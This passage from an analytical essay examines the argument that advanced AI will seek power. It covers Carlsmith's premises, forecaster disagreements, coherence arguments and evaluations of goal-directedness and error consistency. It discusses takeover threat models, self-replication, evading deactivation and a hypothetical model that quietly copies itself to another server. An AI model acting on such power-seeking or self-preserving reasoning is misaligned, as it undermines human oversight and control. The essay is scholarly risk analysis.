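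In 2025 the proposal was a research plan. Researchers had tried the inference methods it relies on only with short theories about particular domains, and no one yet knew whether they would work at a larger scale. The proposal therefore shows that inferring goal-directedness from scientific ability needs an argument, but not that the inference is false. And if companies can build agents sooner and more cheaply, a safer design will not stop them, which is Carlsmith's point about techniques.

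### Two meanings of "planning"

Suppose that capable systems will in fact plan. One could then argue for the propensity premise as follows:

1. The systems that do the most valuable work will plan.
2. Systems that plan will seek power when power would help them.
3. So the systems that do the most valuable work will seek power when it would help them.

The conclusion follows only if "plan" means the same thing both times.

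Carlsmith relies on a careful version of the second step in his case for instrumental convergence. He argues that we should by default expect a system to seek power in a given situation if it would be planning toward a problematic objective there, seeking power would serve that objective, and its models put it in a position to recognise this. He writes that he has tried to build something like the validity of such predictions into his definitions of agentic planning and strategic awareness. He admits that the predictions may fail for looser versions of these concepts, and that people could confuse weak and strong versions at different points in their reasoning.

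A definition can legitimately include a prediction, but someone still has to show that real systems fit the definition. If only systems that respond to the usefulness of power count as APS systems, then whether anyone will build them is partly a question about propensity. Observing that a system can plan a holiday or debug a program is not enough to show that it qualifies.

Some definitions of planning and goal-directedness are much weaker. Carlsmith's definition of an agentic planner covers AlphaGo. Bengio and colleagues say a chess network does "implicit planning" when it proposes a move without searching ahead. They define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A program that sorts items into classes has a preference in this sense if someone has set it to give one class twice the weight of another, but nobody expects such a program to take dangerous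 actions like breaking into a data centre.

In the weak sense, the first premise is now plainly true, but the second is doubtful. Carlsmith describes a version of his electrical grid system that has strategic awareness and plans to favour one town, but never considers plans that involve seeking power. Training might produce this habit, since developers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they can see. He thinks it would be great news if such systems were easy to build, but this looks to him like "a delicate dance", because the system would have to keep ignoring an option it is well placed to notice.

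This worry is strongest for a system that searches widely for any route to its objective. It is weaker for a system whose plans mostly follow patterns from its training, because such a system might never consider the option.

In the strong sense of "planning", the second premise is close to true by definition, but the first needs evidence that we can't get just by watching systems complete tasks. Anyone who uses the weak sense to support the first premise and the strong sense to support the second repeats the mistake that Müller and Cannon found in the classic argument's use of "intelligence". Carlsmith avoids this mistake by sticking to his definitions and warning about the danger. His readers can still make it, for example by assigning a high probability to APS systems because AI agents can already book flights.

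### Ways round the premise

Some other arguments for a worrying conclusion seem to need no premise about the system's own goals, but each has a drawback.

People can supply the aim. A burglar can force the locksmith to open doors, or steal her picks, even if she has no criminal inclinations. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse even their Scientist AI. Someone might use it to design a bioweapon or write election propaganda. A user could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, having other software carry out the answers, and feeding the results back in.

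The premise about propensity is then about people, and history leaves little doubt that some people seek power by any means they can find. But the conclusion also changes, because a person or government takes over using AI, and the remedies include laws and controls on who may use the system. Bengio and colleagues also mention people who might deliberately release a self-preserving system, some because they want AI to replace humanity. Such a system could itself take over, but only because someone had given it the propensity that the argument was meant to avoid assuming.

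Passive loss of control is another route. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain and to achieve them reliably. On their account, people who are in control can:

- set their goals and revise them;
- sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene;
- muster enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
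- keep the different parts of the effort working toward compatible goals.

AI could undermine any of these without gaining control of anything. For example, a ministry that learns about the country only through automated summaries may continue a failed policy for years if the summaries leave out evidence of the failure.

Chin and colleagues connect their account to work by Kulveit and colleagues on gradual disempowerment, in which the economy, culture and the state drift away from human preferences because of the incentives in each. They also cite Bales, who describes three ways AI could disempower people. Domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people, still needs a premise about what the systems would do. The other two can do without one. They are incapacitation, in which AI undermines people's power to get what they want, and disenfranchisement, in which AI systems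 come to play the key role in deciding humanity's future.

This route does without an adversary, so it can't use Carlsmith's explanation of why people would fail to correct the problem. It needs a different explanation, such as that anyone who slows down to check falls behind competitors. It also supports a less severe conclusion. Chin and colleagues say that AI far below superintelligence can cause a loss of control in their sense, and that the potential for this has existed for a long time. They describe control as having levels, and say people can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. A town that no longer understands its own water-billing software has lost some control, but a further argument is needed to get from there to the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

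A footnote by Carlsmith offers a version that doesn't require goals or planning. It considers a system whose behaviour promotes a certain type of outcome in a wide range of complex circumstances. If we should expect this behaviour to carry over to some new circumstance, and seeking power would promote the same type of outcome there, then we should expect the system to seek power, whether or not anything inside it counts as a goal.

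This avoids disputes about what goals are, and it suits systems that people know only by their behaviour. But it keeps the propensity premise, because the conclusion is still about what the system would do. It also stays close to goal-directedness, since a system that brings about the same outcome in many different circumstances behaves much as a goal-directed system would. The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the behaviour will carry over in the required way, which it did not do in the coin game described earlier.

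Carlsmith also argues that developers will reward a system for producing the outcome without any power-seeking they can observe, which weakens the case for expecting power-seeking later. How much depends on whether this training removes the system's tendency to seek power when power is useful, or only the power-seeking that developers can see.

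## Where do believers and sceptics disagree once the capabilities are granted?

Carlsmith assigned a probability to each of his six premises, and a group of superforecasters later did the same. Comparing their figures gives a rough test of whether the dispute has moved from generality to propensity. If it has, the two sides should mostly agree about what people will be able to build but disagree about what the systems would do.

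His figures from 2021, which he compared with the superforecasters' in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), multiply out to about 5% for the whole argument:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. The company Good Judgment asked some of them to review Carlsmith's report, with funding from his employer, Open Philanthropy. They first made forecasts alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, and could make final updates in May 2023. The table gives the medians of their final forecasts.

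| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running product | Superforecasters, 2023 | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment is much harder than building attractive but misaligned systems | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Power-seeking does over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
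| It disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters are not sceptical about capability. They give each of the first three premises a higher probability than Carlsmith does, and the product of those three probabilities is twice his. Their final estimate is far below his only because of the probabilities they give the other three premises.

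In separate questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, half the 80% they gave for APS systems. Defenders of the risk argument would hope for a gap like this when they drop the word "general". Carlsmith notes that the two figures are compatible because the thresholds differ, but he leaves open whether they differ enough to justify such a large gap.

### Why the premises do not multiply to 1%

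The superforecasters' median for the whole argument was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the premises. They need not have made a mistake, because the product of several medians is generally not the median of the products. Suppose three people assess an argument with two premises:

| Forecaster | Premise A | Premise B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
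| Cal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.09 |

Multiplying the medians for A and B gives 0.04, but the median for both together is 0.09. Ann and Cal agree about the conclusion even though they disagree about which premise is weak. For the same reason, we can't treat the superforecasters' six medians as one person's view. Some superforecasters may have doubted mainly that systems would seek power, and others that people would fail to stop those systems.

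Splitting a claim into steps can also bias the estimate. Good Judgment's survey asked about the "multiple-stage fallacy", the worry that people who estimate a long chain of premises get a result that is too low. They may forget to assume that the earlier premises are true, or hesitate to give any premise a probability close to 100%. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a related complaint, that the report asks how humanity might fail to avoid a catastrophe rather than how it would reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Carlsmith and the superforecasters used the same six steps, so this bias could lower both estimates, but it is less clear that it would explain the difference between them.

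### What the later premises mix together

The superforecasters are more worried than Carlsmith about the alignment premise, which concerns how hard it will be to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways. Of the premises, this one comes closest to being about propensity alone, so these figures do not show that sceptics accept the capabilities and doubt the goals.

Forecasters might give the premise about a trillion dollars of damage a low probability for different reasons. One might expect the systems to seek power only rarely. Another might expect developers to keep the flawed systems out of use, or people to stop most attempts while the damage was still small. A single figure of 25% doesn't show how much each of these reasons contributed to it.

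Believers and sceptics differ most, by a factor of eight, over disempowerment. The question is whether AI systems that have already sought power and done enormous damage would go on to disempower all of humanity. That depends largely on how people and institutions respond. The systems' propensity to seek power still matters to some extent, because a system that seeks power only when it needs something is easier to stop than one following a plan to take over. Their capabilities matter too, since overcoming an organised response takes more skill than causing the initial damage.

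If the superforecasters adopted Carlsmith's probability for the trillion dollars of damage and kept their other estimates, the product of their probabilities would rise from 0.2% to about 0.5%. If they adopted only his probability for disempowerment, it would rise to about 1.7%. So most of the gap would remain even if they and Carlsmith agreed about whether systems will seek power on a large scale.

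Carlsmith regards the last premise as substantially a matter of philosophy and ethics. A person could expect AI systems to take permanent control and still think the future might go well, for instance because the systems themselves might have valuable lives.

Carlsmith lowered his confidence somewhat after seeing the results, but he did not move far toward the superforecasters. Their written arguments mostly failed to persuade him, and he was unsure how much to defer to their numbers on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. He also acknowledges that the numbers may deserve more weight than the arguments, because good forecasters may be best at judging how much each consideration matters, and this skill may not show in the reasons they write down.

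### Eight weeks of argument

The two sides may have disagreed because they had not argued enough. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, a participant in a forecasting tournament on existential risk complained that there had been barely any arguing in their subgroup. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up that the Forecasting Research Institute designed partly to address this problem.

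The institute recruited 11 "concerned" participants, all AI safety researchers or other researchers who knew AI well, and 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, members of the opposing groups met in pairs on video calls, summarised each other's views and looked for *cruxes*, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would, on average, change someone's forecast a lot. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

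The main forecast was the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public were taking the risk more seriously. Each group could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap.

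These numbers show only a limited amount about takeover, because the definition of catastrophe covers only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. AI systems could permanently take control of a large human population without causing either. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after deciding that some of the scenarios they had in mind were takeovers of this kind.

The crux that did most to narrow the disagreement between the groups was about capability, namely whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median sceptic 1%. For a typical pair with one member from each group, learning the answer would be expected to shrink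 the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

Most of that convergence would come from a negative answer, which would reassure the concerned participant. A positive answer would make both participants more worried, but the concerned one by much more, widening the gap to about 30 points.

Another question, closer to propensity, was about whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system of their own after it displayed power-seeking behaviour, such as taking control of a bank account or resisting attempts to limit its activities. If this happened, the median sceptic's forecast would still be only 0.20%. A positive answer to the METR question would bring it to 1% in the forecasts that participants spent about an hour on, but only to 0.25% in the ten-minute version. The ten-minute figures for the two questions, 0.20% and 0.25%, are so close that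 they give little reason to think sceptics care more about one kind of evidence than the other. Since both are low, they suggest that most sceptics had further reasons for thinking a catastrophe unlikely.

### How much of the gap is about goals?

The sceptics granted that AI would probably gain very impressive abilities, but not necessarily everything a takeover would require. They gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 there would be AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But several sceptics thought that the remaining few per cent would matter a great deal, or that AI could not gather much power in the physical world without far better robots. The sceptics as a group also gave a 20% chance, against the concerned group's 4%, that people would develop such AI without deploying it widely. The median forecast for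 when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

Participants also estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 through three routes, and these answers are the study's best evidence about propensity.

| Route to extinction | Concerned median | Sceptical median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
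| AI causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| People use AI to cause it intentionally | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 |

Killing everyone is hard by any of these routes, so a general belief that humans are resilient should lower all three estimates. But the groups' estimates differ much more when the AI would have to cause extinction without people intending it, as we would expect if they disagreed about propensity.

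Other explanations are possible. People who misuse an AI can supply money, laboratories and labour, so an AI acting alone would need more abilities. The two groups also disagreed widely about unintentional extinction, so the sceptics did not merely doubt that an AI would want people dead. Finally, the ratios depend on tiny probabilities, which are very hard to estimate. If the sceptics' median for intentional extinction had been 0.1%, the ratio would have been 120.

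Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that a significant part of the disagreement is about whether a capable system would develop dangerous goals. The other three areas they identify are how soon AI will be powerful enough, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

One sceptic, under the alias Gus, estimated a 15% chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction, and thought a few other sceptics would consider this high. Since no sceptic's final forecast of catastrophe was above 2%, Gus must have reduced the 15% by a factor of at least seven for other reasons. These included that superintelligence might not arrive by 2100 and that killing everybody would be difficult.

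The sceptics thought that, of the enormous range of goals a system might have, only a small part would favour wiping out humanity. A system might, for example, be indifferent to people and work on pure mathematics. They also argued that deception and violence have drawbacks, so they may not be useful for most goals. One sceptic expected systems trained on human data to absorb human values. Many accepted that instrumental convergence was possible, but wanted evidence from real systems before calling it likely.

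Some concerned participants replied that an indifferent system could still kill people as a side effect of using the Earth's resources, and that even a limited goal can give a system reasons to seek power. One argued that somebody would eventually build a system with an unlimited goal, and that systems that were safe only because of their limits could not stop it.

In most of this exchange, both sides assumed that AI systems will have goals, and disagreed about what those goals will be or what they will lead the systems to do. But the sceptics gave some weight to a future in which AI remains more like a tool than an agent, and there the question of which goals the systems have might not arise.

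## Does the doubt about coherent goals survive?

The forecasters mostly assumed that AI systems would have goals. Other sceptics instead expect a jumble of habits and half-followed instructions, with no stable ranking of outcomes behind it. The traditional reply is the coherence argument, which tries to show that any sufficiently capable agent will end up with such a ranking, because agents without one waste resources.

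### The money pump

Suppose Mia prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and would pay a dollar to swap any of these fruits for one she prefers. She starts with an apple, and a trader makes her three offers.

| Offer | Mia gives up | Mia gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple and $1 | Cherry | $1 |
| 2 | Cherry and $1 | Banana | $2 |
| 3 | Banana and $1 | Apple | $3 |

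Mia has her apple back and is three dollars poorer, although she wanted each trade when she made it. After a hundred rounds she will have paid $300 for nothing. Philosophers call this a money pump, and the coherence argument generalises from it:

1. If an agent's preferences break certain rules, such as the rule against cycles, someone can offer it a series of choices that leaves it worse off for certain.
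2. A capable agent will not go on accepting certain losses. It will correct its preferences, or its developers will, or less wasteful rivals will replace it.
3. An agent that keeps all the rules acts as if it were maximising expected utility.
4. So capable agents will come to act as if they were maximising expected utility.

The third step is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. Besides the ban on cycles, their rules require that the agent can compare any two options and treats gambles consistently. For example, if Mia prefers an apple to a banana, she should also prefer a coin toss that might win her an apple to the same toss for a banana. The agent only has to choose as if it had a formula in its head.

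Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), connects this conclusion to instrumental convergence. Utility maximisers can come into conflict over resources even when their goals look compatible. For example, someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could settle on red cubes, but they are rivals if there isn't enough energy for both projects.

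### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the conclusion is nearly empty. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his reasoning: any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed.

The first line is easy to prove. For any complete history of a system's behaviour, we can write a function that assigns 1 to that history and 0 to every other. The system has maximised that function. A robot arm that twitches at random perfectly maximises the function that favours those twitches. Mia is also a perfect maximiser if we assume she likes giving dollars to traders. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* therefore concludes that coherence is consistent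 with any behaviour we might observe.

The comment calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to restore a connection is to restrict what the utility function may be about. If Mia cares only about which fruit and how much money she ends up with, no such function explains her trades, and she is making a mistake. Shah accepts that the claim about utility has content once we specify what a system would do in every circumstance, not just what it did. But the restriction to fruit and money assumes that the agent cares about outcomes of a particular kind, which is a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish.

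The philosopher Adam Bales challenges a different part of the argument by denying that an agent has to maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation. Mia can protect herself by looking ahead. Suppose she knows that all three offers are coming. She can see that if she accepts the second, she will also accept the third and finish with an apple and three dollars less. She would rather stop at the cherry, so she accepts the first offer and refuses the second. She has paid one dollar for a fruit she prefers to the one she had, even though her preferences are still cyclic. Philosophers have designed more elaborate schemes that catch some agents who look ahead, but an agent with incoherent preferences loses money to a scheme only if somebody runs it.

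Between them, these objections defeat the coherence argument as a proof. They leave open whether there is some pressure toward coherence, and how much.

### How strong is the pressure?

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended the weaker claim. According to a summary by AI Impacts (2021), the research group that published her post, the coherence arguments may still count against behaviour that they don't rule out. For example, a system that cares about some outcomes some of the time gets less of what it wants because of its inconsistencies, so it has a reason to become more consistent.

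When Grace and Shah discussed this, they disagreed about very little. Shah agreed that the argument makes sense for a system that already has goals in a weak sense. He had objected to the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals, which he thinks doesn't follow from logic or mathematics alone. Grace suspected that the force disappears in systems with no goals. Neither of them knew how strong it was in other systems.

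A year later Grace centred her criticism on that ignorance. She first objects that people use "goal-directed" in several senses. Customers may want one kind of goal-directedness, training may produce another, and the kind that would make a system try to control everything may be a third. She calls anything that pushes toward an outcome without being a true utility maximiser a *pseudo-agent*. Since utility maximisation takes more computation than any physical system could do, humans are also pseudo-agents at best. Pseudo-agents range from a thermostat to a system that would buy research and build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees.

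Grace imagines a household robot near the thermostat end of the spectrum, made from a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably, but it would not look for strange new ways to tidy. It would also have no tendency to become more coherent, because none of its rules leads it to think about improving itself. A more sophisticated system might plan and forecast like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, and still never consider manipulating everybody's brains, because that isn't part of the pattern it learnt.

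Customers might well prefer systems that are less strongly goal-directed. A system that pursues its objective by whatever means are available causes problems for anyone who can't specify the objective perfectly, and these problems arise well short of catastrophe. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

Even a system that tries to become coherent may fail. Grace describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides that the two are equal. Now it prefers apples to bananas, bananas to oranges and oranges to apples, which is just a different cycle. She guesses that such failures are rarer than successful repairs, but says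 she doesn't know.

Her second complaint is that nobody has measured how strong the forces toward goal-directedness are, or how goal-directed a system must be before it can cause a disaster. Identifying a force does not show that it will push any system past that threshold within a given time. I find this hard to dispute, though the same uncertainty means the threshold could be low.

### Hard objectives and strange routes

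Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answer this doubt by defining goal-directedness without utility maximisation. They count a system as goal-directed if it "ensures fairly reliably that some objective will be achieved", whatever goes on inside it. They argue that people will build such systems because people have objectives. If a system only suggests plans and humans carry them out, Jenner and Treutlein apply the definition to the humans and the system together.

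They think the danger depends on how hard the objective is. They agree with Grace that a system can drive a car from A to B without being dangerous. But if humanity as a whole can't currently achieve something, any system that reliably achieves it must, almost by definition, find new ways to do so. They expect most of these ways to include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes objectives harder. For example, an AI that places advertisements well might be enough to win an election, but not once the other party has one too.

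This is a good reply to the tidying robot example, because the robot's designers could not have written rules for a route that nobody knew. It is less convincing as an argument that such systems would be dangerous. A system could reach a hard objective by a new route, such as a proof that no mathematician had found, without buying more computers. We also can't infer from the difficulty of curing cancer how many routes to a cure involve manipulating people, or how likely a trained system is to choose one of them. Jenner and Treutlein say that their view about the hardest objectives, such as preventing anyone else from building a dangerous AI, rests on "fuzzy intuitions".

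They also grant that people will avoid building systems they know will turn out badly. They worry that people won't know, either because the harm is gradual or because methods for controlling AI work well up to some level of ability and then suddenly fail. So the reply depends on predictions about which means a system will use and whether anyone will notice, rather than on ideal coherence.

### Do models fail the same way twice?

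Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the question on real systems. If a model pursues the wrong goal coherently, its failures should resemble one another. If it is a "hot mess", they should scatter. To tell these apart, they gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ among themselves. The share of the error that comes from variance is what they call *error-incoherence*. Suppose the correct answer is 10 and three models each answer four times:

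| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 11, 15, 11, 15 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |

For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of this formula that works on probabilities. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in summer 2025, and generally took at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about a model's own attitudes, for example toward being disconnected.

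In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of its actions. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate on average, but their errors were considerably more scattered. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample, which is hard to reconcile with a stable goal of staying switched on.

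Model size had a less regular effect. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, but the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell much faster than variance as the models grew, so they seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learnt to reach it reliably.

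Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Criticism came quickly. In a post titled *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that error-incoherence is a ratio, so a model that almost never errs can score close to 1 if its errors are scattered, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments, coherence stayed the same or rose with model size, and that bias from lack of ability is different from bias from propensity.

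This last point seems to me the most damaging. A model that picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question thirty times probably has a misconception about chemistry rather than a goal of giving that answer. Most of the tasks therefore measure how consistent a model's mistakes are, and provide little evidence of whether it has aims of its own.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the effect of length. Perhaps a short argument can make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one can make a case for any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of who was answering. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but objects to treating incoherence as one thing, because it has different causes that need different remedies.

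Two of the researchers replied in the comments on RobertM's post. One conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The other apologised for the hastily written blog post, which they had since revised, but stood by the paper. This researcher maintained that size does not consistently make errors more coherent, that the effect of length is extremely robust, and that a system is safer if its misbehaviour varies from run to run.

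That is probably right. But as noted in the first reply, the study did not measure whether the errors within a single run are consistent with one another, and that consistency matters more for a takeover. If a system makes thirty attempts at a task and in one of them spends three hundred steps quietly copying itself to another server, the other twenty-nine don't undo that, however varied they are.

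### Trying hard with blocks

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, came at the problem from the other side, and Shah was among them. They defined goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". A model that fails because it can't do the task loses no marks, but a model that could have done better does. Their score is

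GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average. The model measures well enough to build towers of 17 cm, but it builds towers of 16 cm, so its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

The blocks existed only in text and were between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about 10%, so measuring several times gave a more accurate estimate. To find out what a model was capable of, Everitt and colleagues first gave it the parts of the task separately, such as estimating the height of one block. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it worked as carefully as it had on the parts. In other tasks, the models had to split the blocks into two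 towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the program garbled a fifth of their actions and interrupted them with passages from Wikipedia.

Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted each task 30 times, with three, four and five blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block less often when measuring was only the first step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

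Models did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told their answer didn't matter, but encouragement did not close the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks and, with some exceptions, in a test of whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell. So the score seems to reflect a fairly stable trait, at least in tasks that involve blocks.

The evidence is dated. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because these kept inventing the environment's responses, and developers have since trained systems intensively for long tasks. The evidence also addresses only part of the sceptics' doubt, since the score measures effort toward a goal supplied in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that a model may have been trained to keep its outputs short, and that stopping after one measurement could serve that aim. A model could therefore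 score low while being strongly committed to another goal, and a model that scores high might just be a conscientious assistant with no harmful aims.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises a further problem for tests of this kind. As systems become more capable, good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals, because behaving well may help a system achieve bad ones. The paper therefore examines a model's internal representations as well as its actions, and describes this as a first step.

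### How much consistency does a takeover need?

Carlsmith and Bensinger both say their arguments don't assume utility maximisation, so Shah's and Bales's objections don't apply to them. A system can have shifting, conflicting goals and still be dangerous, as many monarchs have been. But these versions of the argument require a system to pursue one unwanted goal long enough for many steps to add up.

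Suppose that an unwanted plan takes 100 steps, and that at each step the system might abandon the plan for good. If it has a 99% chance of continuing at each step, it finishes the plan in about 37% of attempts (0.99<sup>100</sup>). If the chance is 95%, it finishes in about 0.6%. The second system is far safer, but if a thousand copies of it started the plan, about six would still finish, and the others would leave about 994 abandoned attempts that somebody could notice.

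Real systems can do better than this if they check their work and return to the plan after a lapse. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced variance as theory predicts, and they expect other kinds of error correction to help too. Averaging is often impractical for a system that acts in the world, because it can't undo an action and try again. But developers have a commercial reason to improve error correction, since a customer's hundred-step job requires it as much as a harmful plan would. So I would not count on systems staying generally unreliable for long, especially as they complete longer and longer tasks.

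The sceptic's stronger argument is that developers train systems to do what they are asked consistently, but nobody trains them to deviate in consistent ways, so their deviations may stay scattered even as their work becomes reliable. The Hot Mess results fit this argument, though they have the weaknesses the critics found.

But it holds only where training rewards the right thing. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no serious flaws in what they rewarded, and they expect capable models to fail consistently where the training objective is itself wrong. Karnofsky's mistaken judge, for example, trains a model to consistently tell people what they will accept, and every copy of that model would have learnt to do the same.

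## Does the doubt about a drive to dominate survive?

A system could pursue one goal with perfect consistency and still have no wish to dominate anyone. Many sceptics think takeover stories give machines that wish only because humans write the stories. The neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun made this case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), arguing that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our history, when clever primates used their intelligence to rise in the group. In their view, intelligence is an adaptation like horns, and neither makes an animal want to rule. AI systems never went through natural selection, they argue, so they never needed a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

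Zador and LeCun's evidence comes from other animals. Female Asian elephants are very intelligent and live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Male elephants often fight for dominance, because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Zador and LeCun infer that the urge to dominate is linked more closely to testosterone than to intelligence.

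The psychologist Steven Pinker made much the same argument a year earlier. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he compares the fear of a takeover to worrying that jet planes will swoop down and carry off our cattle because they can outfly eagles. He argues that humans combine reasoning with a desire to beat their rivals because a competitive process produced them. A designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that cook themselves for people to eat. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he had blamed the fear on "a parochial alpha-male psychology" that people project onto intelligence.

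Most defenders of the risk argument agree with the sceptics that intelligence doesn't supply goals, a claim close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. We can't assume an intelligent machine would be kind, as Bostrom concluded, or domineering, as the sceptics conclude. The sceptics have ruled out a drive to dominate as an explanation of takeover, but neither Karnofsky nor Carlsmith relies on one.

The point about evolution is also less secure than it looks. Carlsmith notes that some ways of training AI resemble evolution, such as the league of competing players in which DeepMind trained its StarCraft program AlphaStar. He mentions, though only in passing, that if systems that gather power keep doing better in training, they might come to value power for its own sake.

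### LeCun's recent statements

In August 2025 LeCun responded on LinkedIn to Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to give AI systems nurturing instincts. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun wants engineers to wire systems so that they can act only to achieve the goals people give them, within strict guardrails. The guardrails would include subservience to humans, empathy and many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm around near people while holding a kitchen knife. He considers the guardrails the machine's equivalent of instincts and drives.

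The main reassurance in the 2019 essay was that AI would lack a dangerous drive, whereas here safety depends on engineers installing good drives. A robot needs a rule about kitchen knives because it can stab someone without wanting to dominate them. LeCun was already calling for safeguards in 2019, so his emphasis has changed more than his view.

In 2026 he reportedly made other arguments. According to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he said at Sciences Po in Paris in September that large language models are very limited and not a viable path to humanlike intelligence. In Seoul, 박 reported, he said current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. Both claims are about capability, and better systems could disprove them without acquiring any new drives.

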